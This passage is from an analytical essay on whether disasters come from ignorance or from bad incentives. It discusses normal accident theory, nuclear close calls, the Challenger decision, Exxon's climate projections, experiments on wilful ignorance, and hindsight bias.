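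The weak point is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which is only their judgement. On the same cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points. But they think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and part of their case doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. The Australian Treasury lecture reports a similar result about AI from the economist Charles Jones. In some versions of his model, it is worth spending 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

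An incentive theorist can reply that Olson's logic also applies inside a country, because a country isn't a single actor. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the programme would give each American about $2,000 of benefit at a cost of about $1,200. But a voter who spent months studying pandemics would have almost no chance of changing the policy, so she has little reason to start. The Treasury lecture makes the same point, and adds that politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster.

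This reply is plausible, but it requires dropping part of the claim that the people involved are well informed. If voters would demand the programme once someone explained it, their ignorance is now the obstacle, even if their incentives caused it. The incentive theorist would have the better explanation if voters already understood the programme's value and politicians still neglected it.

### Why people cooperate as much as they do

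Making a pencil takes many people, most of whom never meet. Any theory that self-interest ruins cooperation has to explain why pencils are cheap and plentiful. This cooperation works because everyone who helps make a pencil gets paid, and customers who don't pay don't get one. Protection from a pandemic is a public good, so payment can't work the same way. Governments can solve this problem at home by collecting taxes, the sort of coercion Olson had in mind, but no government can tax the others.

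Human decency helps too. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness would win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. If each country in the table gave foreigners' losses 5 per cent of the weight it gives its own, the catastrophe would matter to it as much as a loss of 88 instead of 40, and it would fund two projects instead of one. That is a real improvement, but a country would have to care about foreigners almost four-fifths as much as about its own citizens before it would fund all six.

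Competition also leaves societies more choice than Alexander's account might suggest. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Rich societies can survive such choices, and technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every practice that puts a society at a disadvantage. He warns that neither condition is guaranteed to last. He thinks a world government, strong agreements between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, keep competition from deciding humanity's future.

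Cooperation without a government often depends on future dealings. A merchant who cheats a customer may lose that customer's business for years, so he has a reason to be honest even if no court would punish him. A country that could destroy its rival in a safe first strike would have no such reason to keep its word, because the rival could not punish it afterwards.

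## The case that organisations and complex technology are the root cause

During the Cold War, neither superpower wanted to start a nuclear war by accident, and both knew roughly how bad one would be. Yet both kept missiles ready to launch within minutes and relied on warning systems that sometimes raised false alarms. Some sociologists and engineers think arrangements like this are dangerous no matter how careful the people running them are.

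Charles Perrow's theory of the normal accident is the best-known version of this view. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail at times, so engineers add alarms and backups. These usually work, but occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, and the safeguards don't stop them.

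### Complexity and coupling

Perrow thinks two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, meaning the parts can affect each other in unexpected ways. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle won't interact strangely with a fault near the end. But a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one can disrupt the other even though they seem unrelated.

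The other property is tight coupling, which lets a failure spread before anyone can stop it. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order and can't be delayed, and there are few spare resources. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher falls ill, the department can find a substitute or postpone the class.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
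| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power plant |

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It began when the pumps stopped supplying water to the plant's steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed, so no water got through. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to release the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

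Cooling water was now escaping. But steam forming inside the reactor pushed the remaining water up into the tank where the operators read its level, so they thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to, and made the accident worse. About two hours later, a new arrival worked out what was wrong. By the end, more than half the core had melted. Perrow thinks that without this person's insight, the whole core could have melted and released large amounts of radioactivity.

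Perrow counts four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. If they had known the valve was open, they could have saved the reactor, so in one sense they were ignorant. But it is hard to see how anyone could have prepared them for every combination of failures. A plant with only 100 parts that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and nearly four million sets of four.

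Deciding who should be in charge during such an accident is also hard. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but complexity requires the operators to decide, because they are best placed to make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow saw no way to meet both needs without an expensive redesign. He concluded that people should redesign, scale back or abandon some of the most dangerous systems.

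### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These organisations trained constantly, learned from small mistakes and made safety a goal at every level. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing, although the navy is otherwise strictly hierarchical. If other organisations can copy this, Perrow's dilemma about who should decide is less serious than it looks.

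This became known as high-reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's description of its main assumption, that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". But while nuclear forces can rehearse their procedures, they can't learn from repeated nuclear wars in the way that a carrier's crew can learn from daily practice landings that go slightly wrong.

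In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. If the high-reliability school was right, he should have found backups that worked and procedures that improved after each mistake. If Perrow was right, close calls should have kept happening in ways nobody had planned for, and safety devices should have caused some of them. The arsenal seemed to support the high-reliability school, because it had plenty of money, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found near-accidents that outsiders hadn't known about, and he sided with Perrow.

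One reason he gives in *Limits of safety*, a conference summary, is that extra safeguards often share a hidden weakness. If a false alarm has to get past two safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, independently of each other, it gets past both once in 10,000 times. But if a shared fault, such as a power cut, also disables both once in a thousand times, the alarm gets through about eleven times in 10,000. A third safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce that to about ten.

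Safeguards can also create dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a missile-warning radar station. The bomber was on patrol so that its crew could check on the station if communications failed. If it had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, the Americans would have lost the radar and the patrol together, and it would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

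Sagan also blames interests within the organisations. As Perrow reports, training was ineffective and people often failed to learn from accidents, because group interests and pressure to get the work done took priority over safety. This helps to explain the near misses, but it also means that the theory relies partly on misaligned incentives, which it was supposed to work without.

### The Cuban missile crisis

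In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes to the area. The Americans told Moscow that they would drop practice depth charges, but nobody passed this on to the submarines' captains, according to *Too Close for Comfort*, a review of thirteen incidents for the think tank Chatham House (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014).

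When charges hit the submarine B-59, Captain Valentin Savitsky couldn't reach Moscow to check whether war had started. He thought it might have, and announced that he was going to attack. But on B-59, three senior officers had to agree before anyone could launch a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders. On another submarine, B-130, the captain ordered torpedoes to be readied mainly to look more willing to fire than he was, because he feared that the political officer would report any reluctance.

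On 27 October, at the height of the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew towards the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to navigate by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him. The American air command in Alaska sent two fighters to escort him home, but because of the crisis they carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones. Each fighter pilot was alone in his cockpit and physically able to fire them. Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

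This incident fits Perrow's theory well. It made sense to collect air samples, to escort a lost pilot and to arm fighters more heavily during a crisis. The three decisions were much more dangerous together, and nobody had planned for the combination.

Another danger in Cuba is easier to explain as ignorance. Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons, intended for battlefield use, and Washington did not know that the warheads had arrived. *Nuclear close calls*, an encyclopedia article, counts 158 Soviet warheads on the island, some of them tactical. On 27 October the British chiefs of staff heard that the United States was planning to invade in two days. American troops could have landed without their commanders knowing that the defenders had nuclear weapons. Better intelligence would have given Kennedy a strong reason to reconsider the invasion, even with the same forces and the same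 rivalry with Moscow.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979 a missile warning system at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, showed a Soviet nuclear attack. Staff checked other radar and found no missiles. Someone had left a training exercise tape in the system. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asked President Carter what kind of mechanism could allow such an incident. In 1980 NORAD changed its rules on the evidence needed for a launch.

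On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. According to Lewis and colleagues, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 2.26 in the morning by a call reporting that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. In a second call he heard that the number was 2,200. He was a minute away from telling the president when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles.

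Perrow's supporters can point out that the 1979 false alarm came from training, a remedy the high-reliability school favours, and that another false alarm followed within a year. The high-reliability school can reply that independent sensors exposed the mistake in time in both cases.

There were fewer checks on the Soviet alarm of September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The rules required him to report an attack at once, and his superiors would have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov doubted the alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system couldn't detect the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflecting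 off the Earth might have set off the alarm.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying the rules. They attribute only three of their thirteen cases to technical faults or stray exercise data, and five others to an escalating conflict. Complex technology therefore explains only some of them.

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and disagrees that luck explains why none of them led to nuclear war. He thinks that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge behaved prudently and none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues' cases include Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for a real attack, but the historian Simon Miles questions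 whether it brought the superpowers to the brink.

The absence of a nuclear war doesn't settle this. If each of Tertrais's 12 technical incidents had carried a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a launch, the chance of getting through all of them safely would still have been 54 per cent. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been 99 per cent. It is more useful to ask what would have happened if the person who stopped each incident had acted differently. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone above Petrov might also have recognised the false alarm. On B-59 the other two officers could not have overruled Arkhipov, but it is unclear what would have happened if he had agreed with his captain. Tertrais is right that prudence matters, but a system that depends on one officer's prudence isn't very safe.

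### Drifting into danger

Some disasters build up over years. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided the seals still had enough safety margin, and approved further flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the rubber. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

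The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. Over several years, damage that had first surprised the engineers came to seem normal, and each safe flight seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found it more worrying than the common view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. NASA later made a similar mistake about foam, which had hit shuttles on earlier flights without destroying them before it fatally damaged Columbia.

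*Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), offers a more general model. Managers keep trying to cut costs and workers keep trying to save effort. These pressures push an organisation towards the boundary of safe operation, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. Rasmussen thinks people who blame "human error" often overlook these pressures, because nobody follows rules to the letter, even when everything goes well.

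An invented example shows why experience can mislead managers. A maintenance team deals with ten dangerous faults a year and makes three independent checks for each, and each check misses one fault in ten. One fault in a thousand gets through, or about one a century. If a manager drops one check to save money, the rate rises to one a decade. But a manager who stays for three years has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no accident. That manager sees the saving in every budget and will probably leave before anyone notices that the danger has increased tenfold.

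*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation shows that the forces Rasmussen describes are enough to cause it, but not how many real accidents happened this way. The example involves both bad incentives and ignorance, since the manager gains from cutting the check and underestimates the danger because nothing has gone wrong yet.

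### Accidents that testing could not prevent

In 1988 part of the cabin roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore off over Hawaii after many tiny cracks in the fuselage joined up. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing's engineers had designed the skin so that a crack would open a flap and release the pressure safely, so they had expected any tear to stay small.

The sociologist John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) uses this case to challenge the idea that every failure comes from an error that someone could have foreseen. A test differs from real use in countless ways, and engineers must rely on their theories to decide which differences matter. They can do this carefully and still be wrong. Downer calls the resulting failure an "epistemic accident". The mistake about lithium-7 before the Castle Bravo test was similar.

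Unlike Perrow's accidents, an epistemic accident can result from a single mistaken belief, even in a fairly simple structure. Epistemic accidents are also easier to learn from. Once engineers knew how the cracks could join up, they could look for them in other planes, whereas the exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island may never happen again.

It is often hard to tell whether an accident was unforeseeable. American investigators, for example, blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage. Downer himself doesn't think all accidents are epistemic. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024 to a simple, preventable error.

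*Rational Accidents* argues that undetectable mistakes can survive even the most rigorous assessment. Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable, partly because airlines fly similar designs millions of times and engineers learn from what goes wrong. Nobody can build up that much experience with new reactors or nuclear warning systems, and their failures may be too destructive to learn from.

### A separate cause or a mixture

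Critics often object that normal accident theory is hard to falsify. An accident at a plant counts as confirmation, while after fifty years of safe operation a supporter can still say that the accident may not have happened yet. Calling accidents inevitable doesn't make the theory much easier to test, because anything with a constant chance of happening each year will happen eventually. High-reliability theory has a similar problem, since its supporters can always say that an organisation that has an accident wasn't reliable enough.

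The theory is testable if it makes a claim about rates, for example that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents than simpler ones run with equal care. Perrow cites a study of petrochemical plants by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties and supported his theory. But when computers failed at the turn of the year 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. In the same article, written around 2001, he predicted that the growth of air travel would guarantee catastrophic accidents every month, but by 2024 Downer could describe a flight endangered by a simple manufacturing or maintenance error as an anomaly.

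Perrow also claims less than his critics sometimes assume. He says that most accidents are preventable failures of single components, and that the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger disasters were avoidable and not normal accidents. He largely blames incentives for the failure to prevent such accidents. Companies push for more production, investigators blame operators because retraining them is cheaper than an overhaul, and the public bears much of the harm. He describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money from currency trading than from preventing losses. It cut its property inspectors and took on riskier properties, and the public suffered more fires and explosions.

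So Downer's cases are mostly a form of ignorance, and Rasmussen's drift starts with incentives and continues because people don't notice the danger. That leaves Perrow with a smaller set of accidents in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. Even in those, the operators would have acted differently if they had understood what was happening. But they could not have learned every combination of faults in advance, and a bigger penalty for failure would not have helped them work out which valve was open.

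The remedy in those cases is to loosen the system so that mistakes have less effect. Lewis and colleagues recommend giving leaders more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which would help even if warning systems kept failing and the superpowers remained rivals. Governments' reluctance to accept this is partly a problem of incentives, because a country that waits may fear losing its missiles to a first strike. Reactors involve a similar choice. Perrow says that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. He also says that American power companies scaled up a smaller, safer navy design to an unsafe size because it made electricity cheaper.

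## The case that incentives produce the ignorance

The operators at Three Mile Island wanted to know whether the valve was open, but other people have less reason to want the truth. A factory owner who suspects that his waste is poisonous may prefer not to test it, and a company whose product kills its customers may prefer that they don't find out. On this view, incentives cause much of the ignorance behind disasters, so that ignorance is not innocent, and it is a mistake to ask whether ignorance or incentives caused the harm.

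When people have an incentive to stay ignorant, better information and better incentives could each prevent the harm, so we can't identify the cause by asking whether either would have prevented it. Suppose a factory owner turns down a free test of his waste. He might have stopped dumping if someone had told him the result. If he had been liable for the damage, he would have taken the test and then stopped. Liability is the better remedy, because an owner who gains from not knowing can leave the test report unread, and he will have the same reason to do so next year.

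If he knows the waste is poisonous and pays consultants to tell the town that the evidence is unclear, he is manufacturing doubt, and the townspeople are the ignorant ones. If he suspects it is poisonous but never tests it, he is keeping himself ignorant, which is called strategic ignorance. If he tests it, gets a bad result and persuades himself that the laboratory made a mistake, his belief is sincere but motivated, because he would have trusted the same laboratory if the result had been good.

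### Keeping other people ignorant

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American cigarette companies manufactured doubt about whether smoking caused lung cancer. From the 1950s, as evidence of the link grew, the companies paid for research and publicity suggesting that scientists hadn't settled the question. An executive at one company wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway found that a few of the scientists who helped the industry later disputed the evidence on global warming too.

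Tobacco companies could block regulation by raising doubts about the dangers of smoking, without convincing anyone that it was safe. If a legislature will act only when it is 80 per cent sure of a danger, a campaign that lowers its confidence from 90 to 70 per cent is enough to stop it from acting.

Researchers can compare what a fossil fuel company predicted in private with what later happened. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

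Supran and colleagues compared each projection with measured warming up to 2019 or the projection's last year, whichever came first. They called a projection consistent with the record if the difference could be statistical noise. Ten of the 16 passed. Some of the others had assumed the wrong amount of greenhouse gas, and 12 passed after they corrected for this. The 16 projections came from 12 separate graphs and tables, 10 of which passed without the correction. The study's headline range of 63 to 83 per cent runs from 10 of 16 projections to 10 of 12 graphs and tables.

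A projection with wide error bars passes such a test more easily, so they also calculated a "skill score", which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. If a projection is typically wrong by 0.1°C and the no-warming forecast by 0.4°C, the score is 75 per cent. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69 per cent, and those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade and outside scientists expected 0.19°C.

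The company's public statements were very different.

| Subject | Inside the company | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 450 | 1.3°C more warming (1982 projection) | "We do not really know" (chief executive, 2015) |
| When scientists could detect human-caused warming | Around 2000, give or take five years (median of estimates from 1979 to 1985) | Scientific uncertainties still limit any such finding (2004) |
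| Quality of climate models | "State of the art" (company scientist on his team's own work, 1985) | "Completely unproven" (chief executive, 1999) |

A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. But its own scientists' projections had an uncertainty of about 21 per cent either way, close to the 16 per cent that independent researchers reported. Those projections excluded the possibility that fossil fuels would cause no warming.

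ExxonMobil rejects the accusation and says that people who claim "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. In the Potsdam Institute's press release *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran calls the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that it has been falsely accused. He isn't a neutral party, since he and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares, as the paper discloses. But the internal documents are in public archives, so anyone can check the calculations.

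A better defence is that a projection which turned out to be accurate may not have seemed trustworthy at the time. Executives could have doubted their own scientists, much as Merck's may have doubted the trial that linked Vioxx to heart attacks. But Exxon's executives almost certainly knew what the scientists thought, because the 1982 projection appeared in a briefing that went to managers throughout the company. The evidence that Exxon had the knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence about what each chief executive believed.

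The company didn't keep the science secret either. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and academic and government scientists were reaching the same conclusions. If the company's statements did harm, it was mainly by making people less willing to believe other scientists.

### Keeping oneself ignorant

Strategic ignorance leaves fewer documents behind, but it is easier to study in a laboratory. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked people to choose between two options, A and B, that paid both them and an anonymous recipient. In the control group, everyone could see that A paid the chooser $6 and the recipient $1, while B paid each of them $5. About 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more.

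People in another group still saw that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but the recipient's payments were hidden. They knew there was an even chance that these were the same as before or swapped, with A giving the recipient $5 and B giving $1. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent never did, according to Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of the research that followed.

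A seems harmless to someone who hasn't looked, because the recipient gets $3 on average either way and B would only lose the chooser a dollar. When the hidden payments were the same as in the control group's game, only 37 per cent chose B, half the control group's share. Of those who had looked, 75 per cent chose B, and none of the others did.

Selfishness alone can't explain why 44 per cent didn't look. A selfish person has no reason to click, because he will take A whatever he learns, but only 26 per cent of the control group took A. If the two groups were alike, at least 18 per cent of the group that could choose whether to look didn't look but would have been generous had they known.

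Laziness probably doesn't explain the ignorance, because people also chose it when finding out took no extra effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two equally easy-to-open folders, one that revealed the recipient's payments and one that didn't. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About 53 per cent opened the folder that kept them ignorant. That figure is imprecise because only 27 of the 54 students made the choice, but Grossman and Hua found a similar rate when they pooled 14 published studies, in which 1,492 of 3,332 people, or 45 per cent, avoided the information.

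*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 people across a wider set of experiments. Forty per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. When people could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. That difference is substantial, but less than half as large as in the original experiment.

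It isn't clear what people gain by not looking. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers never turned the original explanation into a precise theory. They separate three possibilities: people may fear looking selfish to others, think the social rules are looser when the consequences are unclear, or want to avoid feeling guilty. Larson and Capra's participants avoided the information even though nobody could trace their choices, so some of them were probably protecting their opinion of themselves. That makes publicity a less promising remedy than it would be if people feared only looking selfish to others.

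### Deniability

People in institutions also have careers and legal positions to protect. The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The Unknowers* (2019) that ignorance can help powerful people because it lets them deny responsibility afterwards. If a chief executive never receives a written warning, nobody can show that she ignored one. Her staff may learn which reports she would rather not see. Some experimental evidence supports McGoey's argument. Grossman and Hua cite work by Björn Bartling and colleagues in which people who stayed ignorant escaped some of the blame for a bad outcome.

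Badly designed penalties can encourage people to stay ignorant. In the example of the five factories around the lake, each factory's solvent might do 100 of damage a year, including 20 to the owner's own family, and treatment costs 50. Suppose an owner thinks there is an even chance that his solvent is harmful, and he could find out with a free test. If the law makes him pay for the damage only when he knew about it, not testing costs him half of 20, or 10, on average. Testing costs him half of the 50 for treatment, or 25, on average, so he doesn't test. If the law instead makes him pay whether or not he knew, not testing costs him half of 100, or 50, on average, so he takes the test.

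The second law removes his reason for not learning about solvents, though it doesn't itself provide any information about them. Laboratories that under-report accidents may have a similar reason for not learning more, if the report would bring them more trouble than the accident did.

### Denial that spreads

In a clear-sighted organisation, colleagues will usually tell a deluded person that they are wrong. But *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay on these experiments, points out that a biased belief is much easier to maintain when everyone around you shares it. The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models how a whole group can end up in denial although every member has seen the same bad news.

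People in his model care about how they feel while anticipating the future as well as how it turns out. Ignoring bad news spares them dread but leads to worse decisions. Whether ignoring it is worthwhile can depend on what everybody else is doing.

Suppose a firm's employees have put their savings into a project that is going wrong. An employee who ignores the warning signs will waste another 3 of his own money, while one who accepts them will suffer dread equal to a tenth of the loss he expects. If his colleagues accept the news and cut back, the collapse will cost him 20. His dread is then 2, less than the 3 he would waste, so he accepts the news too. If his colleagues keep spending, the collapse will be bigger and cost him 50. His dread is then 5, so he is better off ignoring the signs. Denial spreads because each employee's denial makes the truth more painful for the others.

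A firm could therefore settle into either realism or delusion with the same people and the same evidence. The model also implies that subordinates will tend to copy their leaders' attitude, because leaders' mistakes most affect how bad the future will be.

Bénabou's argument applies to groups whose members' errors hurt one another, such as banks exposed to the same bad loans. Denial doesn't spread if other people's mistakes are helpful. Suppose the residents of a street wrongly believe they will win a prize for the best gardens. Their extra planting gives a realist a nicer street, which makes the truth easier for him to bear. The argument explains how collective denial could arise, but we can't learn from a model how many disasters began that way.

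### Where the view fails

Nobody gained from the Castle Bravo scientists' mistake about lithium-7. Strategic ignorance requires at least suspecting a problem, and they didn't. As far as anyone knows, neither did the early makers of CFCs. A supporter of the incentives explanation could argue that somebody would have checked if there had been money in it, but not funding a question nobody had thought of is very different from avoiding the answer.

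Doubt campaigns can also fail. Many governments now tax cigarettes heavily and restrict where people can smoke. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol despite early scepticism that CFCs were harmful. It is hard to know how long the campaigns delayed action, especially on climate change, where incentives would have slowed action even if nobody had spread doubt. Even if every oil company had publicised its projections in 1982, each country would still have had a reason to leave emissions cuts to others.

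People can also mistake an honest error for a strategy, as Vaughan thinks many did with the Challenger launch. The same risk exists in the laboratory. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment by Christine Exley and Judd Kessler with a control condition that removed any reason to protect one's image. Some of the ignorance disappeared, but much of it seemed to come from causes such as inattention. Ignorance rates also vary from 16 to 73 per cent across the pooled studies, and a Norwegian study found no effect.

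However, Grossman and Hua report that people readily seek the hidden information once ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. Inattentive people wouldn't respond that way, so some of the ignorance in these experiments is strategic, though probably less than the 44 per cent figure suggests.

### Informing people who would rather not know

If people are avoiding information, offering them more of it may achieve little. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster found, in a laboratory and at university canteens, that ignorance about farming practices led diners to eat more meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid the evidence responded especially strongly when they received it, which means they cared, but the effect vanished within two weeks.

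People can also choose who informs them. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which advisers who knew the consequences of each option competed for clients. Clients who didn't want to know picked advisers who kept quiet, so informed advisers made little difference to how ignorant or generous people were.

Changing how people receive the information can work better. In Grossman's experiments, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and it was lowest when the information appeared unless they declined it. Vu suggests making the ethical option the default and moralising less, because people who feel accused have more reason to look away. These are modest measures, and Larson and Capra's participants stayed ignorant even when they had to choose ignorance actively.

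Manufactured doubt calls for a different remedy, because its victims may want the truth. A smoker in 1960 had good reason to learn whether cigarettes cause cancer, and a trustworthy way to tell independent research from industry-funded research would have helped him. The factory owner, by contrast, will use any freedom he has to avoid the answer. A regulator can choose a laboratory, require him to have his waste tested there, and publish the results. If he picks and pays the laboratory himself, as companies often do with their auditors, he can look for one that won't give him the answer.

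## How to tell what caused a disaster

In the invented examples about factory owners, we know what each owner believes and what he stands to gain. After a real disaster, historians have to work out both, and knowing the outcome makes the danger look easier to foresee than it was. Even when they agree on the facts, they may disagree about which of many causes to call "the" cause. So blaming a disaster on ignorance or on bad incentives is a judgement that others can reasonably dispute.

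### Hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reported experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. Israeli students read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only about the two sides' strengths and setbacks, then estimated the probability of four possible results. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence giving the result, which was different for each group. They also estimated how likely each of the four results had been, based on the account.

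| Result | Average estimate by students who didn't know the result | Average estimate by students told that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to 171 per cent, although only one of the four results can have happened, and in fact the British won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events, and the reported result seemed more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported result also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

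In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students a result and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still rated that result 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the result, had answered. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. A historian who asks what a general or a minister could have foreseen has much the same task.

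It can be reasonable to learn from an outcome, but it is a mistake to think one knew it beforehand. Someone who has seen four identical wars, two of them Gurkha victories, should raise her estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after they win a fifth. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) report experiments in which hindsight bias went together with better estimates of new quantities.

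Later researchers disagree about how much the bias matters, though two meta-analyses found effects of similar size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which is about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups compared are equal in size. They called the effect small and estimated that it would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 65th percentile. They found smaller effects for real events than for general-knowledge questions, and for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, so the bias may be weaker for disasters than in the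 average study. But studies that tried to reduce the bias didn't find smaller effects than the others.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. In one of the failures, a Brazilian experiment with 431 people, Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) found no significant difference, and pooling all the comparisons gave only a small effect of 0.12. I think hindsight bias is real, because so many studies of other kinds find it, but Fischhoff's 10.8 points are not a reliable guide to its size.

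Hindsight tends to make ignorance look like a deliberate gamble, and even a modest bias can change the diagnosis. Fischhoff calculated that learning of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, which would turn a 10 per cent chance into 18 per cent. Suppose a safeguard costs 15 and would prevent a loss of 100. At 10 per cent the expected loss is 10, so it was sensible to go without the safeguard. At 18 per cent the expected loss is 18, so the same decision looks reckless, and people start to wonder what the decision-maker gained from it.

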